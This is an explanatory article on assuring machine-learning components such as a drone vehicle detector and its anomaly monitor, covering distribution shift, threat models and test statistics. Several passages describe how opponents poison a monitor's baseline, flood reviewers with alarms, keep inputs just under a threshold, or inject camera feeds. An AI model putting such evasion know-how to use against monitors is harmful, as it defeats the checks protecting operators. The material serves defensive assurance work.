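# Assuring machine-learning components in contested environments: unfamiliar conditions, deceptive inputs and manipulated anomaly thresholds

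## What can go wrong, and what assurance has to show

Assuring a machine-learning component means establishing good grounds for believing a stated claim about how it will behave. A machine-learning component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing that feeds it. Examples include the drone software that picks out vehicles and the part of a control system that recognises a failing pump. Developers mostly test such components on data that resemble the training data, but the components then operate in different weather, over different ground or with a different camera. They sometimes also operate in a contested environment, where an opponent can influence what the component senses, learns from or depends on.

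Engineers get part of their confidence in ordinary software from reading its code, but this helps little with machine-learning components. The behaviour of a deep neural network, the type of model behind most image recognition, depends on parameters, sometimes billions of them, whose values are set during training. A human auditor cannot judge whether such a model is safe simply by looking at its code, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a US committee report on military software. Confidence has to come from tests, mathematical proofs where feasible, checks during use, and an argument that connects them.

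In an invented example, drones send back 10,000 aerial images a day, and a vehicle detector marks the vehicles in each one. A separate program, the anomaly monitor, rates how unusual each image looks. About 10 of the images are truly anomalous because ice has covered the lens, the drone has strayed over terrain absent from the training data, or someone on the ground has laid out something misleading. The monitor sends its alarms to a team that can review 150 a day.

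### From an image to a decision

A classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters. During training, developers give it images with the correct answers, and a procedure gradually adjusts the parameters to make errors fewer and smaller. The vehicle detector in effect applies a classifier to many patches of each image. For each patch, the network computes one raw number for "vehicle" and one for "background", and the standard softmax formula converts these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For example, raw numbers of 2 and 0 give a vehicle score of e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. A rule then turns the score into a decision, for example by marking a vehicle wherever the score exceeds 0.5.

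The formula does not guarantee that an answer scored 0.88 has an 88% chance of being right. How well scores match the real frequency of right answers is called calibration, and the mismatch can be large. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under perfect conditions but failed after what Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, called a subtle tweak. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the developers had trained it to find a single missile from an oblique angle, but the test required it to find several missiles from nearly overhead. Its accuracy was about 25%, while its confidence was 90%. The figures come from Simpson's spoken account, but the failure has an ordinary cause. Training had fixed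 how the program computed its confidence, and the training data included nothing like the new view.

To measure accuracy, developers hold back some of the labelled images and count how many the component gets right. If the vehicle detector gets 980 of 1,000 held-back patches right, its accuracy is 98%, with a statistical margin of roughly 0.9 percentage points either way. That margin covers only the chance variation in which images were sampled. The test estimates the average error over P, the probability distribution that the test images come from. The images in use come from a different distribution, Q, and the result carries over only as far as Q resembles P. Developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all share one distribution, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the closed-world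 assumption. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data the component meets in use differs from the data it learned from. An out-of-distribution input is an individual input unlike anything the training data represents.

A modest shift in the data can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three image classifiers on one public collection of aerial scenes, then tested them on two others, keeping only the classes that the collections had in common. The classifiers scored between 97% and 99% on held-back images from the training collection, but between 84% and 93% on the other two. For the weakest of the three, the error rate rose nearly ninefold, from under 2% to almost 16%, on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of scene. The collections differ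 in geography and in how the images were acquired, so the experiment does not isolate a cause. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) uses simulated aerial images in which only the weather varies, which makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic.

### What an anomaly monitor adds

The vehicle detector has no output to indicate that an image is unlike its training data, so it computes a score even when there is ice on the lens. An anomaly monitor checks for such images. It compares each new image with a baseline, which is a body of normal data or a model of it, to produce an anomaly score. When the score exceeds a fixed value, the anomaly threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

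*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) formally states the basic requirement for an anomaly score. Let f(x) be the likelihood of an observation x under the baseline. A score A respects the baseline if A(x) ≥ A(y) exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y), so less likely observations get higher scores. *CloudShield* (2021), a system that monitors cloud computers for attacks, uses one such score, the negative logarithm of an estimated likelihood. Its designers set the threshold for its model of normal workloads so that 80% of a validation set of normal measurements fell on the normal side. This required no examples of attacks, but it put one in five normal measurements on the wrong side. CloudShield has two further detectors, for harmless programs and for attacks, but the drone team has only its reviewers, who would get about 2,000 false alarms a day if a fifth of its normal images were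 flagged.

An alarm on a normal input is a false alarm, and silence on an anomalous one is a miss. Both depend on the same threshold. Lowering it can only add to the images that trigger an alarm, so it catches more of the anomalies and sweeps in more of the normal images with them. Raising it does the reverse. With invented but plausible rates, the drone team's choices look like this:

| Threshold | Normal images above it | False alarms a day | Anomalies caught, of 10 | Misses | Alarms to review |
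|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2% | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 | 8 | 2 | 108 |
| Low | 5% | 500 | 9 | 1 | 509 |

Only the high and middle settings stay within the limit of 150 reviews. Even at the middle setting, most alarms are false because normal images outnumber anomalous ones by a thousand to one. The team would need a score that better separates normal images from anomalous ones to reduce both false alarms and missed anomalies at once.

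Current scores often do a poor job of separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Almansour and Tonguz also tested six published methods for scoring single images, using one of their classifiers and the collection on which it had done worst. They measured separation by the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image outscores a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The six methods reached between 0.71 and 0.77. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, they raised false alarms on 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. For the drone team, that would mean more than 8,000 false alarms a day. The test was demanding because the unfamiliar images showed the same kinds of scene as the familiar ones, and an iced lens is probably easier to detect. Even so, accuracy can fall as much as Almansour and Tonguz measured without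 a usable warning on any single image.

An unusual image is not necessarily dangerous. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, distinguishes anomalies as rare events, as events distinct from the rest and as abnormal events. It warns that a poor estimate of rarity can cause a huge rate of both false positives and false negatives. For example, a wedding procession may get a high anomaly score although the vehicle detector handles it perfectly, and the detector may miss a truck under a net that gets a low score.

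### Nature, deception and attacks on the monitor

Many failures happen without any action by an opponent. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, list differences between places, any of which can degrade a vehicle detector: environmental conditions, the layout of towns and roads, the types of vehicle, and the resolution, lighting and angle of the images. Infrared cameras depend less on visible light but don't remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds substantial shifts both within and between the infrared drone datasets that researchers use. Few public figures exist for fielded systems. In March 2026, Air Force Times repeated Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024 on Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform.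 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures describe the system as it was then, but they show that difficult conditions can cut a fielded system's accuracy by half or more.

An opponent can also shape inputs so that the component gets them wrong, which is called evasion. Camouflage is one way to do this, and it takes no knowledge of computing. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's impression from the front, not a measurement. Other methods exploit the mathematics of the network. A change too small for a person to notice can alter the output completely, and the National Academies add that an input crafted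 against one network often works on others that do a similar task, even if they were trained on different data. An opponent may therefore be able to prepare an attack on the vehicle detector without having a copy of it.

Attackers can also target the monitor. Someone who can add data to its baseline can make it treat a particular kind of image as normal. Corrupting the data used to train a component or build a baseline is called poisoning. Someone who cannot reach the baseline may still cause so many alarms that the reviewers fall behind, which is called alarm flooding. At the middle setting the drone team has capacity for only 42 more reviews a day, so it would not take many extra alarms to flood it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks that violate a system's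 integrity, by making its output wrong, from those that violate its availability. Poisoning can do either. The taxonomy reasonably excludes ordinary inaccuracy, but whoever has to vouch for the drone system must deal with both inaccuracy and attacks.

The risks from natural change and hostile action have to be calculated differently. Suppose the vehicle detector fails on one odd combination of shadow and road marking that occurs in one image out of 100,000. At 10,000 images a day, the combination occurs naturally about once in ten days and lowers measured accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. An opponent who discovers it can paint it beside every vehicle he wants to hide. The detector then fails on all of those vehicles, although the detector itself has not changed and the accuracy test was sound. For natural conditions, the relevant quantity is the average of the error L(f(x),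 y) over the images x and right answers y that occur in use. For an opponent, the error being averaged is instead the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over every change δ he can make. The same distinction applies to the monitor. Catching 8 anomalies out of 10 describes its performance on the mixture of anomalies in the test, and that rate does not apply to an opponent who can keep his own image just under the threshold.

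*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where he knows only the outcomes. The paper argues that safety assurance should reduce uncertainty to risk wherever certainty is out of reach. Weather records can do this for fog by showing how often it occurs, but no record gives a stable frequency for the choices of an opponent who reacts to the defence. An assurance team therefore has to bound what the opponent can do instead of estimating how often he will do it. Without some bound, the worst case is trivial, because an opponent who can cover the lens defeats every detector.

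Average accuracy can also hide failures caused by natural conditions. A detector that is 98% accurate for fifty weeks of the year and 30% accurate during two weeks of fog averages just over 95%, assuming equal numbers of images each week, but a search party that sets out in the fog will be using a detector that is 30% accurate.

### What counts as assurance

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* quotes an international standard that defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be met. The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the values of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about them. "The vehicle detector is robust" does not qualify because it sets no such limits. An example that qualifies is "On daylight images from the province that supplied the training data, the vehicle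 detector misses at most 5% of vehicles, with 95% confidence." It names a property, a limit and a degree of certainty, and a test could show it to be false. It also states its operating conditions, the range of situations it covers. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the guarantee holds outside those conditions. A model can also fail within them. Their example is a rare traffic sign that falls within a self-driving car's stated conditions but appears in too few training images for the model to learn it.

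Accuracy is one kind of evidence for such a claim. A figure of 98% supports the claim about the province in daylight, weakly supports a claim about the neighbouring province, and does not support any claim about an opponent. Raising accuracy does not also make a model resistant to deception. In slides for NIST, Vassilev notes that developers cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, and that an organisation has to decide which matters more for its use.

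Security is narrower than assurance, though the two are easily confused. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Defense and two research organisations that work with it, describes a hypothetical robot that goes through separate reviews. The penetration testers, who attack the system with its owner's permission, look for familiar software flaws but do not try altered sensor inputs. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not ask what a hostile image could make the robot do. The robot can pass each review, and a printed patch can still send it into an unsafe manoeuvre. This is why a list of completed reviews is a poor substitute for a single claim that covers the whole system. The framework's top-level claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes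 without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

Certification is an authority's decision that a product meets stated requirements. (In this field, a certificate can also mean a mathematical proof that an output cannot change under a given set of input changes.) The authority may rely on the assurance evidence, ideally presented as an assurance case, which is a structured argument that ties the evidence to the claim. But the authority decides at one point in time, and the claim has to stay true afterwards. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make a declaration of assurance depend on the activities that maintain it, including fresh validation at intervals or after particular events. For the drone team, such events would include a new camera, or the first discovery of a truck under a net that both the vehicle detector and the monitor had missed.

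## Stating the operating conditions and the adversary

A tester cannot yet check the claim that the vehicle detector misses at most 5% of vehicles on daylight images from one province, because "daylight" might include dusk and the claim gives no altitude. A road looks different from 200 metres up than from 2,000. The tester needs a list of measurable variables with a limit on each. Someone on the ground may want the detector to fail, so the tester also needs an adversary model, a written statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

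### Choosing variables and limits

The idea of writing down operating conditions comes from the car industry, where engineers call them the operational design domain. The definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) names limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the paper adds that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Variables get round this, because a few limits can cover any number of situations. With invented limits, the drone team's list might look like this:

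| Variable | Limit | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Farmland, villages and roads inside the province | Satellite position and a land-cover map |
| Height above ground | 200 to 600 m | Altimeter and terrain map |
| Camera tilt | At most 30° from straight down | Camera mount |
| Light | Sun at least 15° above the horizon | Date, time and position |
| Weather | No rain or snow, visibility at least 5 km | Nearest weather station, every hour |
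| Camera | Same model as in training, clean lens | Serial number, and a sharpness test on each image |
| Vehicles | Cars, vans and trucks at least 20 pixels long and at least half uncovered | None during flight |

Separate limits are not enough when the variables affect each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the variables and their ranges from the relations between them, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. For the drone team, height and tilt together determine how long a car looks. Suppose a car 4.5 m long spans 25 pixels when the camera looks straight down from 600 m. Tilting the camera by an angle θ puts the car farther away and, if the car points along the line of sight, also foreshortens it. Each effect multiplies its length in pixels by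 cos θ. At 30° the car spans 25 × 0.75, or about 19 pixels, which is too short even though height and tilt are both within their limits. The team therefore also has to keep the height below 750 cos²θ metres, or about 560 m at full tilt.

That relation follows from geometry. Others depend on processes as complex as the weather, and Christensen and colleagues consider them almost impossible to define beforehand. They propose deriving the conditions from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation xᵢ gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single value:

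α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A situation x counts as inside the operating conditions if α(x) reaches a threshold, which is set to limit how many valid, held-back situations the method wrongly excludes. Suppose the drones had flown only at 300 m and 500 m, and each function had a width of 50 m. Then α would be 0.92 at 320 m but only 0.25 at 400 m. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would exclude 400 m, which a table listing "300 to 500 m" would include. The method can therefore find gaps that experts overlook. But it describes where the drones have flown, which may not be where the mission needs them. The detector may also perform badly in a situation that the records cover well.

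### What the data and the model cover

Hodge and colleagues distinguish these cases with a diagram of regions. W is everything the system could meet in the world, C is the part of W inside the stated conditions, and M is the part that the model represents. Where C extends beyond M, the training data were missing or wrong. B marks the gaps inside M where the model failed to learn something during training. In their traffic-sign example, the rare sign lies in C but outside M, and a Chinese sign lies outside C because the car is meant for Europe. A sign falls into B if the model failed to learn it because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score.

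For the drone team, an image taken through an iced lens lies outside C. A truck with a net over a third of it lies inside C, but outside M if the training images contained few nets. The combination of shadow and road marking that makes the detector fail once in 100,000 images may belong to B, since shadows and road markings are both common in the training data. The team can deal with ice by recognising it and not relying on the detector, and with nets by collecting more images or narrowing the claim. The combination is harder to deal with. A monitor that compares images with the training data is unlikely to give this one a high score, so the team has to search for such failures, as an opponent will.

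Aviation engineers have deliberately narrowed a component's operating conditions. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a component that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. No simple formula links the parameters to the weight, so the developers could not specify the right output for each input. They could specify the operating conditions, and they allowed these to be narrower than the range of inputs the system accepts wherever the data were thin or the model behaved poorly. The component must also output a validity flag, which is false whenever the inputs fall outside the operating conditions.

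Narrowing the operating conditions makes a claim easier to support, but the claim then covers fewer flights. If the drone team found that long shadows caused errors and raised the minimum sun angle from 15° to 40°, a province at 50° north would have no valid images from late September to late March. A team that narrows its conditions should report how much of the planned use they still cover.

### The opponent's goal and moment

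Security researchers usually call an adversary model a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claimed defence is often either trivial or impossible to falsify. An opponent can defeat it by covering the camera lens, or the defender can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, because nobody has stated what the opponent can do.

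*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks by three independent choices, which give eight classes. The attacker may influence the training data or only exploit the finished model. He may want misses, which let something harmful through, or false alarms, which obstruct normal operation. He may target one particular input, such as a commander's car, or any input of a broad kind. The NIST taxonomy (2025) also separates attacks by stage, and it adds the theft of information about the model or its training data as a goal. For the drone team, theft matters mainly because it would help an opponent prepare the other attacks.

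Established terms for attacks can mislead because sources define them differently. Barreno and colleagues use "availability" for attacks that block normal operation, usually through false alarms. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US research organisation MITRE, uses it for attacks that make the model unacceptably slow or stop it altogether. A drone team that claims to have "tested availability" may therefore have measured only computing time. A plain description of the opponent's goal, such as "the opponent wants more alarms than we can review", avoids this ambiguity.

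### What the opponent knows

Most of this literature starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that evaluators often assume the opponent knows at least the learning algorithm and the features it uses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) assumes, at a minimum, that the opponent knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can submit inputs and see the outputs. These assumptions are practical because methods leak when staff change jobs or suppliers serve several customers, and a team cannot replace its whole detection method after every leak.

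A defence can still rely on a secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and that the opponent cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh random choice for every input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because anyone who knows the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector.

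An earlier paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) warns against the opposite error. An opponent who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the exact classifier, but assuming this much knowledge may be too pessimistic. NIST likewise describes attacks that need little or no inside knowledge as the most practical. A team can heed both warnings if it is careful about what it concludes. If a detector withstands a fully informed opponent, it also withstands a less informed one with the same means. If it fails, a real opponent may still find it hard to defeat, but the team then has to show why that opponent could not get the missing knowledge. Barreno and colleagues prefer to err towards overestimating the opponent, which seems the less serious mistake for a military drone.

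### Putting numbers on capability

Research papers often treat an attacker's knowledge and capability as either present or absent, according to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the inputs during use, the labels or the source code, and access to query the model. The list is useful for finding omissions, but "controls training data" could mean control of one image or all of them.

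Huang and colleagues describe two ways to quantify an attacker's control over the data. In their insertion model, the attacker can change a small share of the data however he likes, as a spammer does by sending his own messages. In their alteration model, he can change any of the data, but only by a limited amount. They applied the alteration model to a detector of unusual network traffic. An attacker who saw only the traffic at his own entry point and raised average traffic by 10% during training increased the share of later attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%.

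Researchers commonly write the limit on changes to inputs during use as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the original input x and the altered input x′. One choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues call such limits highly restrictive and an imperfect match for real threats, but defend them because they make robustness precisely measurable. Attackers who use physical means do not set pixel values directly. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and lamps aimed at the sensor. Limits for these are areas, distances and numbers of objects.

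The threat model should also include the resources an attack requires, if the amount would matter to the adversary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds to compute instead of one.

### The drone team's claims in full

With the table of operating conditions attached, the drone team can now write its claim about natural conditions. The part about the monitor takes the form that Hodge and colleagues recommend, which is a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate:

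> Within the operating conditions and without interference, the vehicle detector misses at most 5% of vehicles and marks at most one false vehicle per ten images. Over all images that the drones send back, the monitor catches at least 80% of anomalous images and raises alarms on at most 1% of normal ones. Each figure holds with 95% confidence.

The limit on false vehicles is necessary because a detector that marked every patch would never miss anything. The second claim concerns the opponent, and its numbers are again invented:

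> The opponent wants vehicles to pass unmarked and without an alarm, or wants more alarms than the team can review. He acts during flights and while the team collects images for the monitor's baseline, which the team rebuilds every month. He has copies of the detector and the monitor and knows the threshold, but not which images will be randomly selected for the next baseline. Objects he has placed appear in at most 1% of images, or 100 a day. He can put one painted or printed panel of up to 2 m by 2 m on or beside each vehicle. He cannot touch the drones, the radio link or the team's computers. He has €50,000 and three months to prepare. Within the operating conditions, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of the vehicles he treats pass unmarked and without an alarm. The team reviews every alarm on the day it occurs.

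Writing this down exposes a problem before anyone runs a test. At the middle threshold, the team already expects 108 alarms a day. If all 100 of the opponent's images also raised alarms, the total would be about 208, but the team can review only 150. The team would have to change the threshold, find more reviewers or withdraw the last sentence.

The opponent's powers also depend on the operating conditions. At 600 m, where a pixel covers 0.18 m of ground, his panel fills about 120 pixels, and at 200 m it fills about 1,100. The vehicle's image grows in the same proportion, but a test that fixed the panel's size in pixels would match only one height.

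### How these statements fail

Some conditions look precise, but no instrument can check them in flight. The weather station may report 5 km of visibility while fog fills a valley 30 km away. The condition in the last row of the table is even harder to check, because confirming that every vehicle is at least half uncovered would require a vehicle detector that already worked. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that limits on the whole system do not always match limits on the data that reach the model. The paper cites work on camera-guided landing that translates the system's conditions into required characteristics of the image. The drone team could similarly replace visibility with a minimum contrast, which it can compute for each image, but it cannot replace the condition on netting this way. Since the opponent decides how much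 of a truck to cover, excluding covered trucks from the operating conditions would let him decide when the claim applies. Netting therefore belongs in the adversary model, with a limit on how much he can use.

An adversary model can also be so narrow that it covers only the attacks the defence already stops. Suppose the drone team solved its problem with alarms by limiting the opponent to 40 images a day, because its reviewers have room for 42 more. The claim would then hold, but the limit would be based on the reviewers' capacity rather than on anything known about the opponent. Carlini and colleagues regard testing against an opponent unaware of the defence as a bare minimum, and they say that passing this test in no way suggests that the defence will withstand other opponents. They also say that attackers who test a defence should respect its stated limits. This is fair, but it means that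 testing alone will not expose limits that are too narrow. The limits need to be justified by evidence that does not depend on the defence, ideally from before the team chose it.

Documented attacks can provide some of that support. The September 2025 release of ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contained 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It also introduced a rating of the evidence behind each technique, in which "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, lists physical countermeasures as "demonstrated" and links them to an exercise in which MITRE's testers evaded a face-identification system. This is good reason to include printed panels in the drone team's model, but it does not show how often an opponent would use them. A technique's absence from the catalogue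 also does not justify leaving it out of the model.

The most serious omission may be the path that data take to the model. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) identifies points open to attack from physical objects through the sensor, the digital image and its preprocessing to the model itself. Many evaluations cover only part of this path. NIST leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, and Carlini and colleagues place errors introduced into the data pipeline outside the scope of defences against altered inputs. These are reasonable ways to divide research, but an attacker can target any part of the path. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* records a fraud in which attackers used a virtual camera app to feed generated video to a facial recognition service. They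 passed as the victim in a tax system and sent invoices to supposed clients. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports a similar scenario, devised by a security company's testers, in which software replaces the live camera feed. Testing the recognition model against printed masks would not have covered either attack.

The pipeline can also fail without an adversary. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that expects temperatures in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) accordingly makes the preprocessing and the system's architecture responsible for giving the component only inputs consistent with its operating conditions.

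The drone team assumes in its adversary model that the opponent cannot interfere with the radio link. The team may leave protection of the link to its security engineers, but the claim then depends on their evidence that, for instance, each drone digitally signs and dates its images and the receiving software rejects any image that fails the check. Without such protection, an opponent with access to the link could replay yesterday's pictures of an empty road. The detector would correctly find no vehicles in them, and nothing in the pictures would trigger the monitor's alarm.

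## Measuring how accuracy falls outside the training conditions

The drone team's operating conditions exclude falling snow but allow snow on the ground. On a clear winter day, a drone can stay within every limit in the table while photographing snow-covered fields, which may be almost absent from the training data. The team's claim covers those images too, so the team has to measure how well the vehicle detector works on them. In the examples below, accuracy is the share of images in which the detector marks every vehicle and nothing else.

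### Kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y in the training data, and Q(x, y) their joint distribution once the component is in use. The standard names for distribution shifts depend on which part of the distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y | x) = Q(y | x). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The causes they list include faulty cameras, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and biased sampling of the training data.

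In label shift, P(y) ≠ Q(y) but P(x | y) = Q(x | y). For example, vehicles look the same as before but become more or less common. Suppose the detector marks 95% of the patches that contain a vehicle and 1% of those that do not. If half of the test patches contain vehicles, about 99% of its marks are correct. In an evacuated district where only 1% of patches contain vehicles, the detector makes on average 9.5 correct marks and 9.9 false ones per 1,000 patches. Fewer than half of its marks are correct, although it distinguishes vehicles from background as well as before.

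In concept shift, P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), so the right answer for the same input changes. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the Maven targeting system, mentions that Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. If the drone team's commanders decided that wrecks no longer count as vehicles, "vehicle" would become the wrong answer for an image of such a tank, even though the image would look the same as before. Comparing new images with old ones could not reveal the change.

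Real changes rarely fit one definition. Snow changes the colour of the ground, which looks like covariate shift, but people also drive less in winter. The right answer for almost the same image can change too. A smooth mound beside a farmhouse is probably gravel in July but may well be a car buried in snow in January.

### Why a good test score may not carry over

A model can rely on a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data. Suppose a model that looks for vehicles could classify 92% of image patches correctly by object shape, in any conditions. In the training data, it could classify 96% correctly by ground colour, because most vehicles there stand on pale roads. Training favours the rule with fewer errors, so the model may rely on ground colour. When snow covers both roads and fields, the ground is all one colour, and a model that uses only ground colour can only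 guess. Testing on images held back from the same data would not expose the problem, because most vehicles in those images also stand on pale roads.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that the success rate of Maven's models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The change in background may explain the drop, but the figures do not establish this, because the review does not define success and other conditions may also have differed between the two countries.

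Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, learn from far more varied data but can also depend on familiar associations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues showed leading models of the time pictures of well-known things with a detail changed, and asked them to count, for example, the stripes in an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. The models' average accuracy was about 17%. Varied training data had not removed the problem in these models, though newer ones may do better.

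Sometimes the training data do not determine which features a model will use. Many settings of the model's parameters then give almost the same error under P but different errors under Q. Researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on images with artificial changes such as pixelation.

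For the drone team, a snow test result therefore applies only to the copy of the detector that was tested. If the team retrains the detector on the same images with another seed, it has to repeat the test, even if accuracy on the ordinary test set stays at 95%. Training five copies and comparing them over snow would show how much the result depends on chance. The team could also choose the best copy this way, but it would then need to measure that copy on fresh snow images, because the highest score in a comparison is partly due to chance.

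### Splitting the results by condition

Suppose the detector is 95% accurate in clear weather over bare ground and 60% accurate over snow. If snow appears in 10% of the test images, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60, or 91.5%. In a winter month when snow appears in 70% of images, it is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60, or 70.5%. An opponent who can choose when to move his vehicles will wait for snow, and accuracy on the images that matter to him will be 60%. He does not have to alter a single image to achieve this. The general formula is

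A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k

where aᵢ is the accuracy in condition i and wᵢ is the share of images taken in that condition. The team can measure the accuracies once and recalculate A whenever the shares change. For an opponent who controls only the timing, the relevant figure is the smallest aᵢ. Even that is an average over all the snow images, and he may know that the detector does worst on white vans.

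Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this idea into a method for safety-relevant components. They divide the operating conditions into situations, each a combination of values such as rain, low wind and daytime, and estimate the failure rate separately for each one. They then weight the estimates by how often each situation is likely to occur. They compared this method with a single pooled failure rate in a test on a road-scene detector, and they argue that the pooled rate hides gaps in the data and weaknesses in particular situations.

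CUBICS also records how much evidence supports an estimate. For n observations with two possible outcomes, the usual setting gives an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), which is 1 with no observations, 0.17 with 10 and about 0.005 with 385. An untested situation therefore appears as unknown, even if the average result is good.

CUBICS calculates how often a situation occurs by combining separate estimates for each condition, assuming the conditions are independent. If 10% of the drone team's images show snow and 20% have a low sun, independence implies that 2% show both. But if snow appears only when the sun is low, the true share is 10%. The team can avoid this error by counting the combinations directly in its flight records.

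### How many images each slice needs

The images that share a condition form a slice of the test set. If a slice contains n independently sampled images and the detector's accuracy on them is p, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To measure an accuracy of 90% to within 3 percentage points, the team needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 385 labelled images.

Three bands of height, two bands of sun angle, and ground with or without snow make twelve slices, so the team needs about 4,620 images. It has to pick them by condition, then use the formula for A to restore the real proportions. If it picked them at random and a tenth showed snow, the six snow slices would average 77 images each, and the margin at 90% accuracy would grow to 6.7 points.

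Rare conditions often have the least data. *CF-YOLO* (2022) introduced a public collection of 2,100 photographs of real snowy scenes, graded by how much snow covers the objects. The "normal" grade has 1,000 images and the hardest has 100. With 100 images, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points if measured accuracy is 90%, and nearly 10 if it is 60%.

The formula is unreliable for very small slices. If the detector gets 10 out of 10 images right, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation shows that a detector with 74% accuracy would get all ten right one time in twenty, so the team can claim with 95% confidence only that accuracy is at least 74%.

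The drone team's written claim limits the share of vehicles the detector misses, and an estimate just under that limit does not support the claim. With 385 independently sampled vehicles, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% only if the detector misses 11 or fewer (2.9%). The smallest test that could support the claim has 59 vehicles and no misses, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

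If the twelve slices are independent and each interval has a 95% chance of containing its slice's true accuracy, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The team can widen the intervals so that there is at least a 95% chance that all twelve contain the true accuracies. Keeping the 3-point margin would then take about 820 images per slice, or nearly 10,000 in all. If the team cannot collect that many, it can report the ordinary intervals and treat an unusually bad slice as a reason to collect more images there.

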